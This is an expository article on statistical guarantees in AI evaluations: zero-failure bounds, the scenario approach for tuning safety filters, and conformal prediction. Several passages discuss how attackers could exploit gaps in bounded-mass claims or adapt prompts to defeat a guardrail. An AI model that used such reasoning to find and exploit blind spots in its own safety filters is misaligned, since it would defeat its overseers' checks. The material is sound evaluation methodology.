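# Statistical guarantees about whole regions of inputs in AI evaluations

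## What it means to make a claim about a whole region of inputs

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of inputs, usually written prompts, and counts how many of the responses meet a standard. The result is usually a pass rate on a fixed list, such as refusing 520 of 520 harmful requests. A statistical guarantee about an input region instead bounds, with a stated confidence, how often the model fails across a large set of possible inputs, most of which nobody has tried. Researchers in robust control, statistics and computer science have each developed methods for making such claims, and these methods share a vocabulary and a small amount of probability theory.

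A pass rate by itself describes only performance on the list of requests tested. A program that stored a polite refusal for each of the 520 requests and complied with everything else would have a pass rate of 100%. In its *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because the benchmark questions are only one selection from that population. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Sometimes only the questions on the list matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published set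 of questions. This is rarely true of safety claims, because users also make requests that are not on the list.

### Regions, distributions and failures

A claim about untested inputs has to specify which inputs it covers, and this set is called the input region. For example, a template with nine blanks and ten fillers for each blank generates a region of a billion prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for specifying richer regions. In one example, the nodes of a graph are harmful questions, and edges join questions with related meanings. Each path through the graph is a conversation with one question per turn, and the region is the set of all such paths.

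A region defines which inputs a claim covers, and the input distribution sets how likely each of them is to come up in a test. An evaluator could choose uniformly among the paths in the graph or favour paths that end in the worst questions. The region would be the same in both cases, but the measured rates would probably differ. The deployment distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the system receives in actual use, need not match the test distribution.

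A grader must also decide what counts as a failure. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, call the grader a safety oracle, and their mathematics works equally well with a blacklist of words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads the model to produce an output that the grader counts as a failure. Changing the model, the distribution or the grader can therefore change the failure rate.

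### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose for now that the model always gives the same output to the same input. Write D for the input distribution and F for the set of inputs on which the model fails. An evaluator might want to assert any of the following:

- No input in the region fails, so F is empty (the universal claim).
- At most a share ε of the probability mass fails, so D(F) ≤ ε (the bounded-mass claim).
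- The next input fails with probability at most α (the next-input claim).

A single failure refutes the universal claim, but random sampling cannot establish it without covering every input. In principle an evaluator could prove it from the network's weights, but Chaudhary and colleagues argue that such methods do not scale to modern language models and that isolated failures are inevitable in input spaces this large. They conclude that practical certification has to be statistical. Their specifications are bounded-mass claims that state precisely the distribution, the property and the required probability. For example, a specification might state that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts.

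A bounded-mass claim, unlike the universal claim, leaves room for failures that an attacker can exploit. Suppose D is uniform over the template's billion prompts. Fixing the filler in three of the blanks leaves a million prompts, one thousandth of the region. A model could fail on all of them and the bounded-mass claim with ε = 0.1% would still be true. This hardly matters to a user who picks prompts at random, but an attacker who discovers the combination can produce a failure whenever he likes. The claim gives no protection against him because he does not draw his prompts from D.

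For a model that nobody adjusts, the bounded-mass and next-input claims are nearly equivalent, because the next draw fails with probability D(F). The difference matters when the evaluator uses the test data to set something, such as the threshold of a filter that blocks suspicious outputs, because an unlucky sample then produces a bad threshold. A bounded-mass claim comes with a confidence level, 1 − δ, which is the share of repeated samples in which the procedure would yield a true bound. A next-input claim has a single probability that averages over lucky and unlucky samples. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the same distinction between the next-input guarantee, which concerns one new case, and the guarantee with a separate confidence level, which concerns any number of new cases given the data in hand.

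A bounded-mass claim implies a next-input claim, but the reverse does not hold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is good, meaning that the next case passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities gives an overall failure probability of at most ε + δ − εδ, a result that appears in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022). For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this bound is 5.95%. A procedure that produces a perfect threshold for nineteen samples in twenty and a useless one for the twentieth satisfies the next-input claim with α = 5%. But a developer who drew the twentieth sample has shipped a filter that never works. Developers typically set one threshold and serve many users with it, so the bounded-mass claim is usually more useful.

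### Chance in the prompt and chance in the output

Language models can give different outputs for the same input because they choose each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. Each prompt x therefore has its own failure probability, q(x), and the failure rate over the input distribution is the average of q(x) across prompts.

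Nazeri and colleagues study q(x) for a single fixed prompt. In one experiment they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any response that named one of three acids as a failure. With ordinary sampling, limited to a thousand tokens, they found no failures and got an upper bound of about 26%, which is what about a dozen responses without a failure would give. They then searched the tree of possible responses and added up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they found. At temperature 1.0 this gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion. The model can fail on this prompt, but no feasible amount of sampling would be likely to reveal it. Even a tight bound on q(x) for this prompt would be no evidence about any other prompt.

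Suppose model A fails every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 1%, and a test with one response per prompt cannot tell them apart. If the evaluator samples five responses per prompt and counts the prompts with at least one failure, the share is still 1% for model A but 4.9% for model B. The bounded-mass claim also needs restating, because every prompt in the region can make model B fail. The evaluator has to choose between bounding the average of q(x), the probability of failure on prompt x, and bounding the share of prompts on which q(x) exceeds some limit.

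Wang's paper gives the general rule by applying the law of total variance. The total variance of a score is the variance of the expected score across questions ("data noise") plus the average variance among answers to the same question ("prediction noise"). Model A has only data noise, and model B has only prediction noise. Extra responses to the same prompts reduce prediction noise but not data noise, so a thousand responses from model A to one prompt give no more information than one response.

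Real models lie between these extremes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A grading model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Temperature accounted for some of this variation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of five responses in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

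Published results do not always make clear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The figures support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to such a response. Users see individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the card because it does not give the number of harmful responses.

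### The bound after zero failures

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts from D, samples one response to each and sees no failures. How high could the failure rate p still be? If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the limit for small medical trials by setting this chance equal to the error one is willing to accept:

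(1 − u)^n = δ, and therefore u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were above u, the probability of seeing no failures would be below δ. The bound u is the zero-failure case of the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures, u is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly δ. Whatever the true rate is, at most a fraction δ of repeated samples will have a failure count low enough to put the bound below it.

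For 95% confidence, u is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

Kaur works through an example with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. With no failures and δ = 0.05, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The rule of three gives 0.58%. Some authors, such as Nazeri and colleagues, split δ between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper bound to 0.71% for the same result. A report should therefore state whether its bound is one-sided.

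The 0.57% bound means that if the failure rate on the test distribution were any higher, a clean run of 520 would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is about 0.5%. At 0.1% it is 59%, so a clean run of this size is weak evidence against rarer failures. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that an evaluator who used it on many models would publish a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty. We can't tell from the clean run alone whether this is one of those times.

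The figure of 0.57% is also not an estimate of the failure rate, or the probability that the next prompt fails. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example in which the upper bound is far from the probability of a failure in the next case. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent used in radiology, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent had a known reaction rate of 0.15%. Using a prior centred on that rate, they calculated a 0.022% probability that the next patient reacts, about one-eightieth of the bound. Other priors gave quite different answers. Data with no failures cannot determine this probability alone, so anyone who wants a forecast has to choose a prior and defend it.

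### What has to hold for the bound to be true

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if p stays the same, so the model, its system prompt and its temperature must not change during the test. The certificate (the bound, its confidence level and its distribution) covers only that configuration. If developers use the failures to retrain the model and then rerun the same prompts, those prompts are no longer fresh draws.

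The grader matters as much. Larsen had two models grade the same 35,005 responses. One found full compliance in 5.6% of them and the other in 8.3%, or 2,915 responses, of which the first had labelled 940 as refusals. A single grader can also be inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the labels differed. A bound from a clean test applies only to the rate of failures that the grader detects. If the grader catches only 70% of real failures, a bound of 0.57% becomes 0.82%. An evaluator who has never checked the grader against careful human judgement does not know which correction to make.

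The derivation assumes that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one fixed distribution and no draw affects another. So ten paraphrases of one request are not ten independent trials. When an expert attacker adapts each probe to the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes.

Claims about only the next input need a weaker assumption than i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that i.i.d. data are sufficient but that such guarantees need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the items leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Prompts drawn without replacement from a finite log are exchangeable, though not independent. For 521 exchangeable prompts, the probability that the first 520 pass and the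 last one fails is at most 1/521, or 0.19%, because a lone failure is equally likely to fall in any of the 521 positions and these events are mutually exclusive. This bound applies to the chance, before testing starts, of a clean test followed immediately by a failure. Exchangeability alone does not bound the chance of a failure given that the test was clean.

AdvBench is a fixed list, and Larsen kept 491 of its entries after removing exact and near duplicates from the prompts he had pooled. The figure of 0.57% applies to AdvBench only if the list is treated as 520 independent draws from a wider distribution of harmful requests, which someone then has to specify. Even with a proper sample, the deployment distribution could differ from the test distribution. In Kaur's extreme case, every failure lies in a part of the region that test inputs almost never come from but user inputs almost always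 do. The system then probably passes the test without a failure but fails constantly in use. To rule this out, an evaluator has to assume some link between the two distributions, because the test results cannot establish one.

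## Theorems from robust control: the scenario approach

The bound after zero failures holds only if nobody adjusts the system in response to the test, but developers often want to use the same data to choose the system's settings. A team with a few hundred harmful prompts might use them to set the threshold of a safety filter, and then want to know what fraction of unseen harmful prompts the filter will miss. The scenario approach, a body of theory from control engineering, gives a bound on that fraction without a second set of prompts.

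### Designs that must satisfy infinitely many constraints

A control engineer has to choose the settings of a controller, such as an autopilot, without knowing exactly how the aircraft will be loaded or what wind it will meet. Each combination of these unknowns is a case, z, and the design, θ, is a list of d numbers. The constraint f(θ, z) ≤ 0 means that the design performs acceptably in case z. The engineer wants the best design that satisfies the constraint in every case, and there are usually infinitely many cases.

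Computers can quickly solve many problems with a finite number of convex constraints. A constraint is convex if every design on the straight line between two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Problems with infinitely many convex constraints are often much harder to solve. As Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) put it, "though convex is easy, robust convex is difficult". Worst-case designs can also perform badly, because a single extreme case may determine the whole design.

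In the 1950s Charnes and Cooper introduced a weaker requirement, the chance constraint, which allows f(θ, z) > 0 with probability at most ε. This is a bounded-mass claim about a design that the engineer has yet to choose. Finding the best design under a chance constraint is usually intractable too. In *Uncertain convex programs* (2005) and *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006), Calafiore and Campi proposed replacing the infinite set of constraints with a random sample. The 2006 paper gave an explicit number of samples that would be enough.

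### The method and its theorem

The engineer draws N cases independently from a distribution D and finds the cheapest design that satisfies those N constraints, ignoring all the others. Call this design θ*. Its violation probability, V(θ*), is the probability that a new case from D breaks its constraint. The engineer cannot calculate V(θ*) without knowing D, and it varies from sample to sample. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for any D

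P(V(θ*) > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i).

P is the probability over random draws of the N cases, ε is the violation probability the engineer will tolerate, d is the number of design parameters, and C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of seeing fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. To get confidence 1 − δ, the engineer chooses N large enough that the right-hand side is at most δ.

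The objective and the constraints must be convex in θ, and the sampled problem must have a solution, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The constraints can depend on z in any way, so a case can be a prompt or a gust of wind.

In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, the program finds the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The strip has three parameters (slope, height and width), and the theorem gives 99.999% confidence that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. For the same example, the 2006 bound on the probability of error was 48.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

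### Why a few sampled cases decide the bound

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d parameters has at most d of them, however many cases the engineer samples. Three points on the edges determine the strip, and deleting the other 1,647 would leave it unchanged.

Those 1,647 points therefore work much like a test set. Suppose the engineer knew in advance which d cases would be the support. The design would depend only on those d cases, and the other N − d would be fresh draws. A design with a violation probability above ε would satisfy all N − d fresh draws with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−d). But any d of the N cases could be the support, so adding up the C(N,d) possibilities gives the 2006 bound, C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

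Campi and Garatti sharpened this for problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Each sample then has one support set, so the probabilities of the possible support sets must add up to 1. This holds for every sample size only if a design fitted to just d cases has a violation probability of at most α with probability α^d. Putting this distribution into the calculation gives the theorem's formula as an equality. Problems with fewer support constraints do at least as well.

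In problems of this kind, the distribution of V(θ*) does not depend on D. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*. They fitted a prediction band with three parameters to 100 simulated patients, repeated this a thousand times, and then did the same with a different population. The straight-line model suited the second population much better, so the bands were narrower, but V(θ*) had the same distribution both times, with a mean of 3/101. A wrong assumption about the data can therefore produce a poor design, but it does not invalidate the certificate.

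### Tuning a safety filter

Suppose a classifier scores each prompt for harmfulness, and a filter blocks every prompt that scores at least t. A low threshold blocks many innocent prompts, so the developer samples N harmful prompts and picks the highest t that still blocks all of them. This is a scenario program with d = 1, and its only support constraint is the lowest-scoring prompt in the sample. The theorem's right-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, exactly as for a clean test of a fixed system, so choosing the threshold takes the same number of prompts as testing one fixed in advance. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, N is 299.

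Now suppose there are four classifiers, and the filter blocks a prompt when a weighted sum of their scores plus an offset totals at least 1. The parameters are the four weights and the offset, so d = 5. Each sampled harmful prompt adds the constraint that its total must be at least 1, which is linear in the parameters and therefore convex. The objective could be to minimize a convex penalty on high totals for a fixed set of innocent prompts. The required N is now 913, since the right-hand side is 4.99% with 913 prompts and 5.02% with 912.

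A common shortcut is N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), which *From Global to Local* (2026) uses to verify learned predictions of which states a control system can reach. It would require 1,600 prompts here, so solving the exact formula is worthwhile. The number of cases grows fairly slowly as the confidence level rises. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, 95% confidence takes about 1,570 cases, and Campi and Garatti's table gives 2,942 for 99.999%.

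### Choosing and certifying with the same data

Instead of using this theory, the developer could split the 913 prompts, tuning the five parameters on 614 and keeping 299 for a test at the 1% level. In a problem that always has five support constraints, the test has no misses only if all five support prompts of the full set land in the tuning portion, which has a probability of about 14%. Otherwise, the test has at least one miss and the developer cannot certify 1%. With the scenario theorem, the developer can certify 1% from the same 913 prompts every time and use all of them to choose the filter.

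The miss rate on the tuning prompts is zero by construction, so the developer can't just report that. Garatti and Campi (2023) warn in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* that even when a method allows some misses, the observed rate can be severely misleading, because optimisation favours designs that do unusually well on the sample. The theorem corrects for this through d.

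The guarantee does not correct for trying several kinds of filter and keeping the best. Each certificate has its own chance δ of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of M is wrong can be as high as Mδ. A developer comparing ten single-threshold filters at 95% overall confidence needs δ = 0.5% for each, which raises the required sample size N from 299 to 528. This correction works if the developer lists the ten candidates before sampling, but it does not cover an eleventh filter that the developer invents to suit the prompts after reading them.

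### Dropping awkward cases

One harmful prompt that looks innocent to every classifier could force the filter to block half of all ordinary traffic. Campi and Garatti, in *Variable Robustness Control*, allow the engineer to drop such cases. Their procedure removes the case whose removal improves the cost most, solves the problem again and repeats. After k removals the right-hand side of the theorem becomes

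C(k+d−1, k) Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i).

The longer sum accounts for the k cases that the design now fails, and the factor in front accounts for being able to choose which cases those are. For the single-threshold filter, this factor is 1 and the result matches the Clopper-Pearson bound for k failures. Dropping one prompt therefore raises N from 299 to 473. For the five-parameter filter, the factor is 5 and N rises from 913 to about 1,300.

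The trade can be well worth making. In the paper's example, a controller with two parameters had to limit the fluctuations of an uncertain system, and the design used 5,427 sampled versions of that system. Dropping 60 of them cut the guaranteed variance of the output from 6.04 to 1.42. The bound on the violation probability was then 2.5%. The true probability was 1.2%, which the authors could calculate because they had built the example.

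### Designs without convexity

Without convexity, d no longer limits the number of support constraints. In *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi draw a problem with two parameters in which all six sampled constraints are support constraints. They therefore measure the design's complexity after finding it. The engineer looks for a small subset of the sampled cases that would have produced the same design, for example by deleting cases one at a time and restoring any whose deletion changes the design. The bound depends on the size s of this subset.

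With 1,000 cases and 99.9999% confidence, their bound on the violation probability is 5.4% for s = 6 and 7.7% for s = 11. A convex problem with d = 6 would get about 2.5% from the same number of cases. Much of this gap came from the method of proof. The newer formula in Garatti and Campi's 2023 paper, which also doesn't assume convexity, gives about 3.1% for s = 6. But the engineer can't fix N in advance to reach a given ε, because s is unknown until the design is finished.

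The newer formula also requires that the order of the cases not affect the design. Adding cases that the design already handles must leave it unchanged, and adding a case that it fails must change it. Exact optimisation with a tie-breaking rule meets these conditions, but ordinary neural network training does not, because the weights keep changing even when the network already handles the new examples.

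*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends this theory to properties that played no part in the design. Suppose the developer of the five-parameter filter later asks how often the weighted sum for a harmful prompt reaches 1.2, which would leave a margin for error. The method counts the sampled prompts that fall short of 1.2, adds any support prompts not already counted, and looks up the bound for the total. With 1,000 prompts and five support prompts, the general bound on missed prompts is about 1.4% at 95% confidence. If seven other prompts fall short of 1.2, the total is twelve and the bound for the stricter property is about 2.5%. The developer needs no new prompts, but has to divide δ among the properties when checking several.

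### Which conditions fail for language models

The convex theorem is no use for certifying the training of a language model, because the constraints are not convex. The midpoint between two acceptable sets of weights may be a useless model. A language model also has far too many parameters. In problems with exactly d support constraints, the average violation probability is d/(N+1), so a bound of 1% requires more than a hundred cases per parameter. Even a linear filter that reads 4,096 numbers from inside a model, with an offset, would need about 420,000 prompts. The non-convex theory replaces d with the measured complexity, but measuring it means repeating the training with cases removed, perhaps thousands of times.

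The cases also have to be i.i.d. The 2021 review calls this assumption limiting, and researchers are still trying to relax it. The review suggests cutting dependent data into independent episodes, which for a chatbot could mean treating a whole conversation as one case. If the model's outputs are random, a case is a prompt together with its sampled response. The assumption fails altogether when an attacker adapts to the filter.

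An evaluator with a finished model has no design parameters to choose, but can still use the theorem by treating a score limit as the design. Suppose a grader gives each response a numerical harm score, and the program finds the smallest limit that no sampled response exceeds. The limit is the only parameter, so d = 1, and after 299 independent draws the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of draws would score above the highest score in the sample. Elementary statistics gives the same answer, so the scenario approach adds little unless someone is tuning design parameters. This may be why a literature search found no full scenario program that evaluates a large language model.

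### Filters and hallucinations

The closest application to language models is in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026), which tunes a guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts. Attackers change their prompts in response to the guardrail, so the input distribution depends on the guardrail's design. The algorithm repeatedly deploys a guardrail, samples the prompts it receives, and solves a scenario program on them to produce the next guardrail, using increasingly large samples. In their simulation, the guardrail and the attackers' prompts settled into a stable equilibrium.

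The certificate for each round covers the prompts that the previous guardrail attracted, but the new guardrail will attract different ones. The two distributions coincide only at the equilibrium. Zhu and Han prove that the process converges if, among other conditions, a small change to the guardrail changes the distribution of prompts only slightly. An attacker who finds a new kind of jailbreak and immediately switches to it would violate this condition. The theorem therefore covers gradual adaptation, which the standard theory does not, but it doesn't cover sudden discoveries.

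*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a chance constraint but not the scenario program. For one fixed prompt, the system samples responses and a checker marks each as valid or not. The system uses these marks to decide whether the probability of an invalid response, such as one with a made-up fact, is within a set limit. After every response, it updates a bound on this probability that remains valid no matter when sampling stops. If the bound shows that the probability is within the limit, the user receives the next response. If the bound shows that it is over the limit, or the question is still undecided when sampling ends, the system declines to answer.

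The independence assumption is easy to defend here because the system generates the responses itself under fixed settings. Mohandas also explains why filtering by confidence is not enough. If a model invents facts in 10% of its responses and is equally confident in all of them, no confidence threshold can lower that rate. In experiments on factual questions and questions that take several steps of reasoning, the method stayed within its risk budgets and quickly identified prompts that could not meet them, while the confidence-based methods did not control risk consistently.

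The main drawback is the number of samples required. Even with no invalid responses, the formula needs about 300 responses to certify a budget of 10% at 95% confidence, and about 32,000 for a budget of 1%. The exact bound for a sample size fixed in advance needs 29 and 299. Part of the difference comes from allowing sampling to stop at any time, and part comes from an inequality that is loose for rare events. The system also has to start again for every new prompt.

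### Certificates for neural controllers

Scenario programs are more common in the control of physical systems, including systems run by neural networks. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles and places scenario-based guarantees within one of three main types. Many of these articles use barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and satisfies inequalities that prevent the system from crossing into the unsafe states. The inequalities have to hold at every state, so finding a barrier certificate is again a design problem with infinitely many constraints.

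Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, represent a related kind of certificate as a neural network. To keep the scenario program convex, they apply it only to the weights of the last layer. The constraints are linear in those weights, so the program can include a very large number of sampled states. This worked for systems with at least 10 dimensions, whereas their method for proving the inequalities everywhere reached its practical limit at about five. The scenario method handles more dimensions, but the inequalities may fail on a small set of states.

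*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose equations are unknown. It compares the scenario approach with an older theory based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The older theory covers more kinds of certificate but typically needs more samples. The paper also questions the guarantee in an earlier paper, which used the same error allowance at several stages of inference without dividing it among them.

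Wu and colleagues sample states uniformly from the safe region, so their certificate covers a share of the region's volume. They argue that uniform sampling is natural when the system's behaviour is unknown, because it gives every state equal weight. The system may visit some states far more often than others in operation. However, the theorems hold for any sampling distribution, so an engineer who knew the deployment distribution could sample from that instead.

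## Theorems from statistics: conformal prediction and risk control

The scenario approach turns a sample of harmful prompts into a filter threshold and a bound on how often the filter will miss such prompts. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, also turns a sample into a threshold. Developers mostly use it to add a margin of error to a model's answers. Its basic guarantee is about the next input, so it needs only exchangeable data.

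### Setting the threshold

Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice medical questions and assigns a probability to each option. The developer wants the system to return a list of options, called a prediction set, that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used method, split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

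1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when answer y looks wrong for input x. Here it can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to option y.
2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each of n calibration questions, none of which the model saw in training.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
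4. For a new question, return every option with a score of at most q.

With 500 calibration questions and α = 10%, q is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15, which might be one option for an easy question and all four for a hard one.

The proof is a counting argument. Let k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. If the n calibration scores and the score of the new question's correct answer are exchangeable and have no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α. Ties can only increase this probability.

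The n + 1 matters in small samples. With ten calibration scores and α = 10%, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, which covers a new case 10/11 of the time, or 91%. Using n instead would set it at the ninth, which covers only 9/11, or 82%. If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough, and the system has to return every option. For α = 1%, this happens whenever there are fewer than 99 calibration cases.

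The argument makes no assumption about the quality of the model. If the scores are random noise, the sets still contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but only because they include about 90% of all options. The developer must, however, choose the score before looking at the calibration data. As with the scenario approach, the guarantee does not apply if the developer tries two models and keeps the one that does better on that data. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this case as an exercise in their textbook.

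### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage, because the probability averages over both the calibration set and the new case. It can mislead a developer who calibrates only once. If the developer calibrates the earlier single-threshold filter on 299 harmful prompts with α = 1%, then k is 297, and the filter lets through the two most innocent-looking prompts. The next harmful prompt gets through with probability 3/300, or exactly 1%. The scenario program, by contrast, lets none of the 299 through and certifies with 95% confidence that at most 1% of harmful prompts would get through.

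Calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage that a particular threshold achieves on new cases. If the data are i.i.d. and the scores are continuous, each score's percentile in the true distribution of scores is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores' percentiles. It therefore follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, with mean k/(n+1). For the filter, this is Beta(297, 3), and the miss rate has a 42% chance of exceeding 1%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a developer draws a calibration set whose threshold gives too little coverage.

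More data narrows the distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 10%, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this sample size sufficient for most purposes, but it is less satisfactory for rare failures. At α = 1%, the same 1,000 cases typically give a miss rate between 0.5% and 1.7%, so a filter at the top of that range misses more than three times as many harmful prompts as one at the bottom.

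A developer who wants a bounded-mass claim can run the same procedure with a stricter α, chosen so that the Beta distribution gives probability δ to coverage below the intended target. For the filter, this gives the same threshold as the scenario program. The correction requires i.i.d. data, because under exchangeability alone the coverage may not be close to its average, however large the sample.

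Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer to the new question, so it needs no separate calibration set. It has the same marginal guarantee as the split version, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which its coverage is zero on a fraction of roughly α of datasets. The split version cannot fail this way on i.i.d. data.

Both kinds of coverage concern one new case at a time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of covering all of m new cases is at least (1−α)^m and approaches this value as the calibration set grows. If a filter misses 1% of harmful prompts, it has about a 37% chance of blocking all of 100 independent ones.

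### Why individual inputs get no guarantee

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have 90% marginal coverage. Similarly, a filter could block every harmful prompt in one language and none in another.

If the developer knows the groups in advance, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each one. Each group then needs its own calibration data, with at least 99 cases for α = 1%. Extending this approach to a separate threshold for every input cannot work when inputs are continuous, because any method that guarantees 1 − α coverage at each input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits this result to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014).

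The proof compares two distributions. The second is the same as the first, except that with some tiny probability the case drawn is exactly (x, y), where x is any input and y is any answer, even an absurd one. The chance of drawing x in any other way is zero, so y is always the correct answer to x under the second distribution, and the method must include y with probability at least 1 − α. But a calibration set of ordinary size will almost certainly look the same under both distributions, so the method must include y with that probability under the first distribution too. This holds for every y, so the method is no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability 1 − α and nothing otherwise.

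Prompts are strings of text, so they are not strictly continuous, but this makes little difference in practice. If a template generates a billion prompts, a calibration set of a few thousand leaves almost all of them with no data of their own. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that the difficulty persists even for some weaker targets. A method can approach coverage at each input as the sample grows if the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. That assumption is hard to defend for language model safety, because some jailbreaks turn a refusal into compliance with a small change of wording.

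### Losses other than a miss

Coverage treats all errors as equally bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss with a loss, which can be any number with a known maximum B. The loss must never increase as the system becomes more cautious. For example, a grader could rate the harm in each response from 0 to 1, and the loss could be that rating if the filter lets the response through and 0 if it blocks it. If λ is the strictness of the filter and R̂(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

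n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, the harm ratings of the responses let through during calibration can add up to at most 9, such as nine responses rated 1 or eighteen rated 0.5. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

The term B/(n+1) comes from assigning the new case the largest possible loss, B. If the developer could see the new case's actual loss, they could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases within α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The λ given by the formula is always at least as strict, and a stricter λ never increases the loss, so the same bound holds.

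This guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets. In one of the paper's experiments, a model marked polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. Each run used 1,000 images for calibration, with α = 10%, and another 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the loss probably exceeded 10% in a large minority of the splits.

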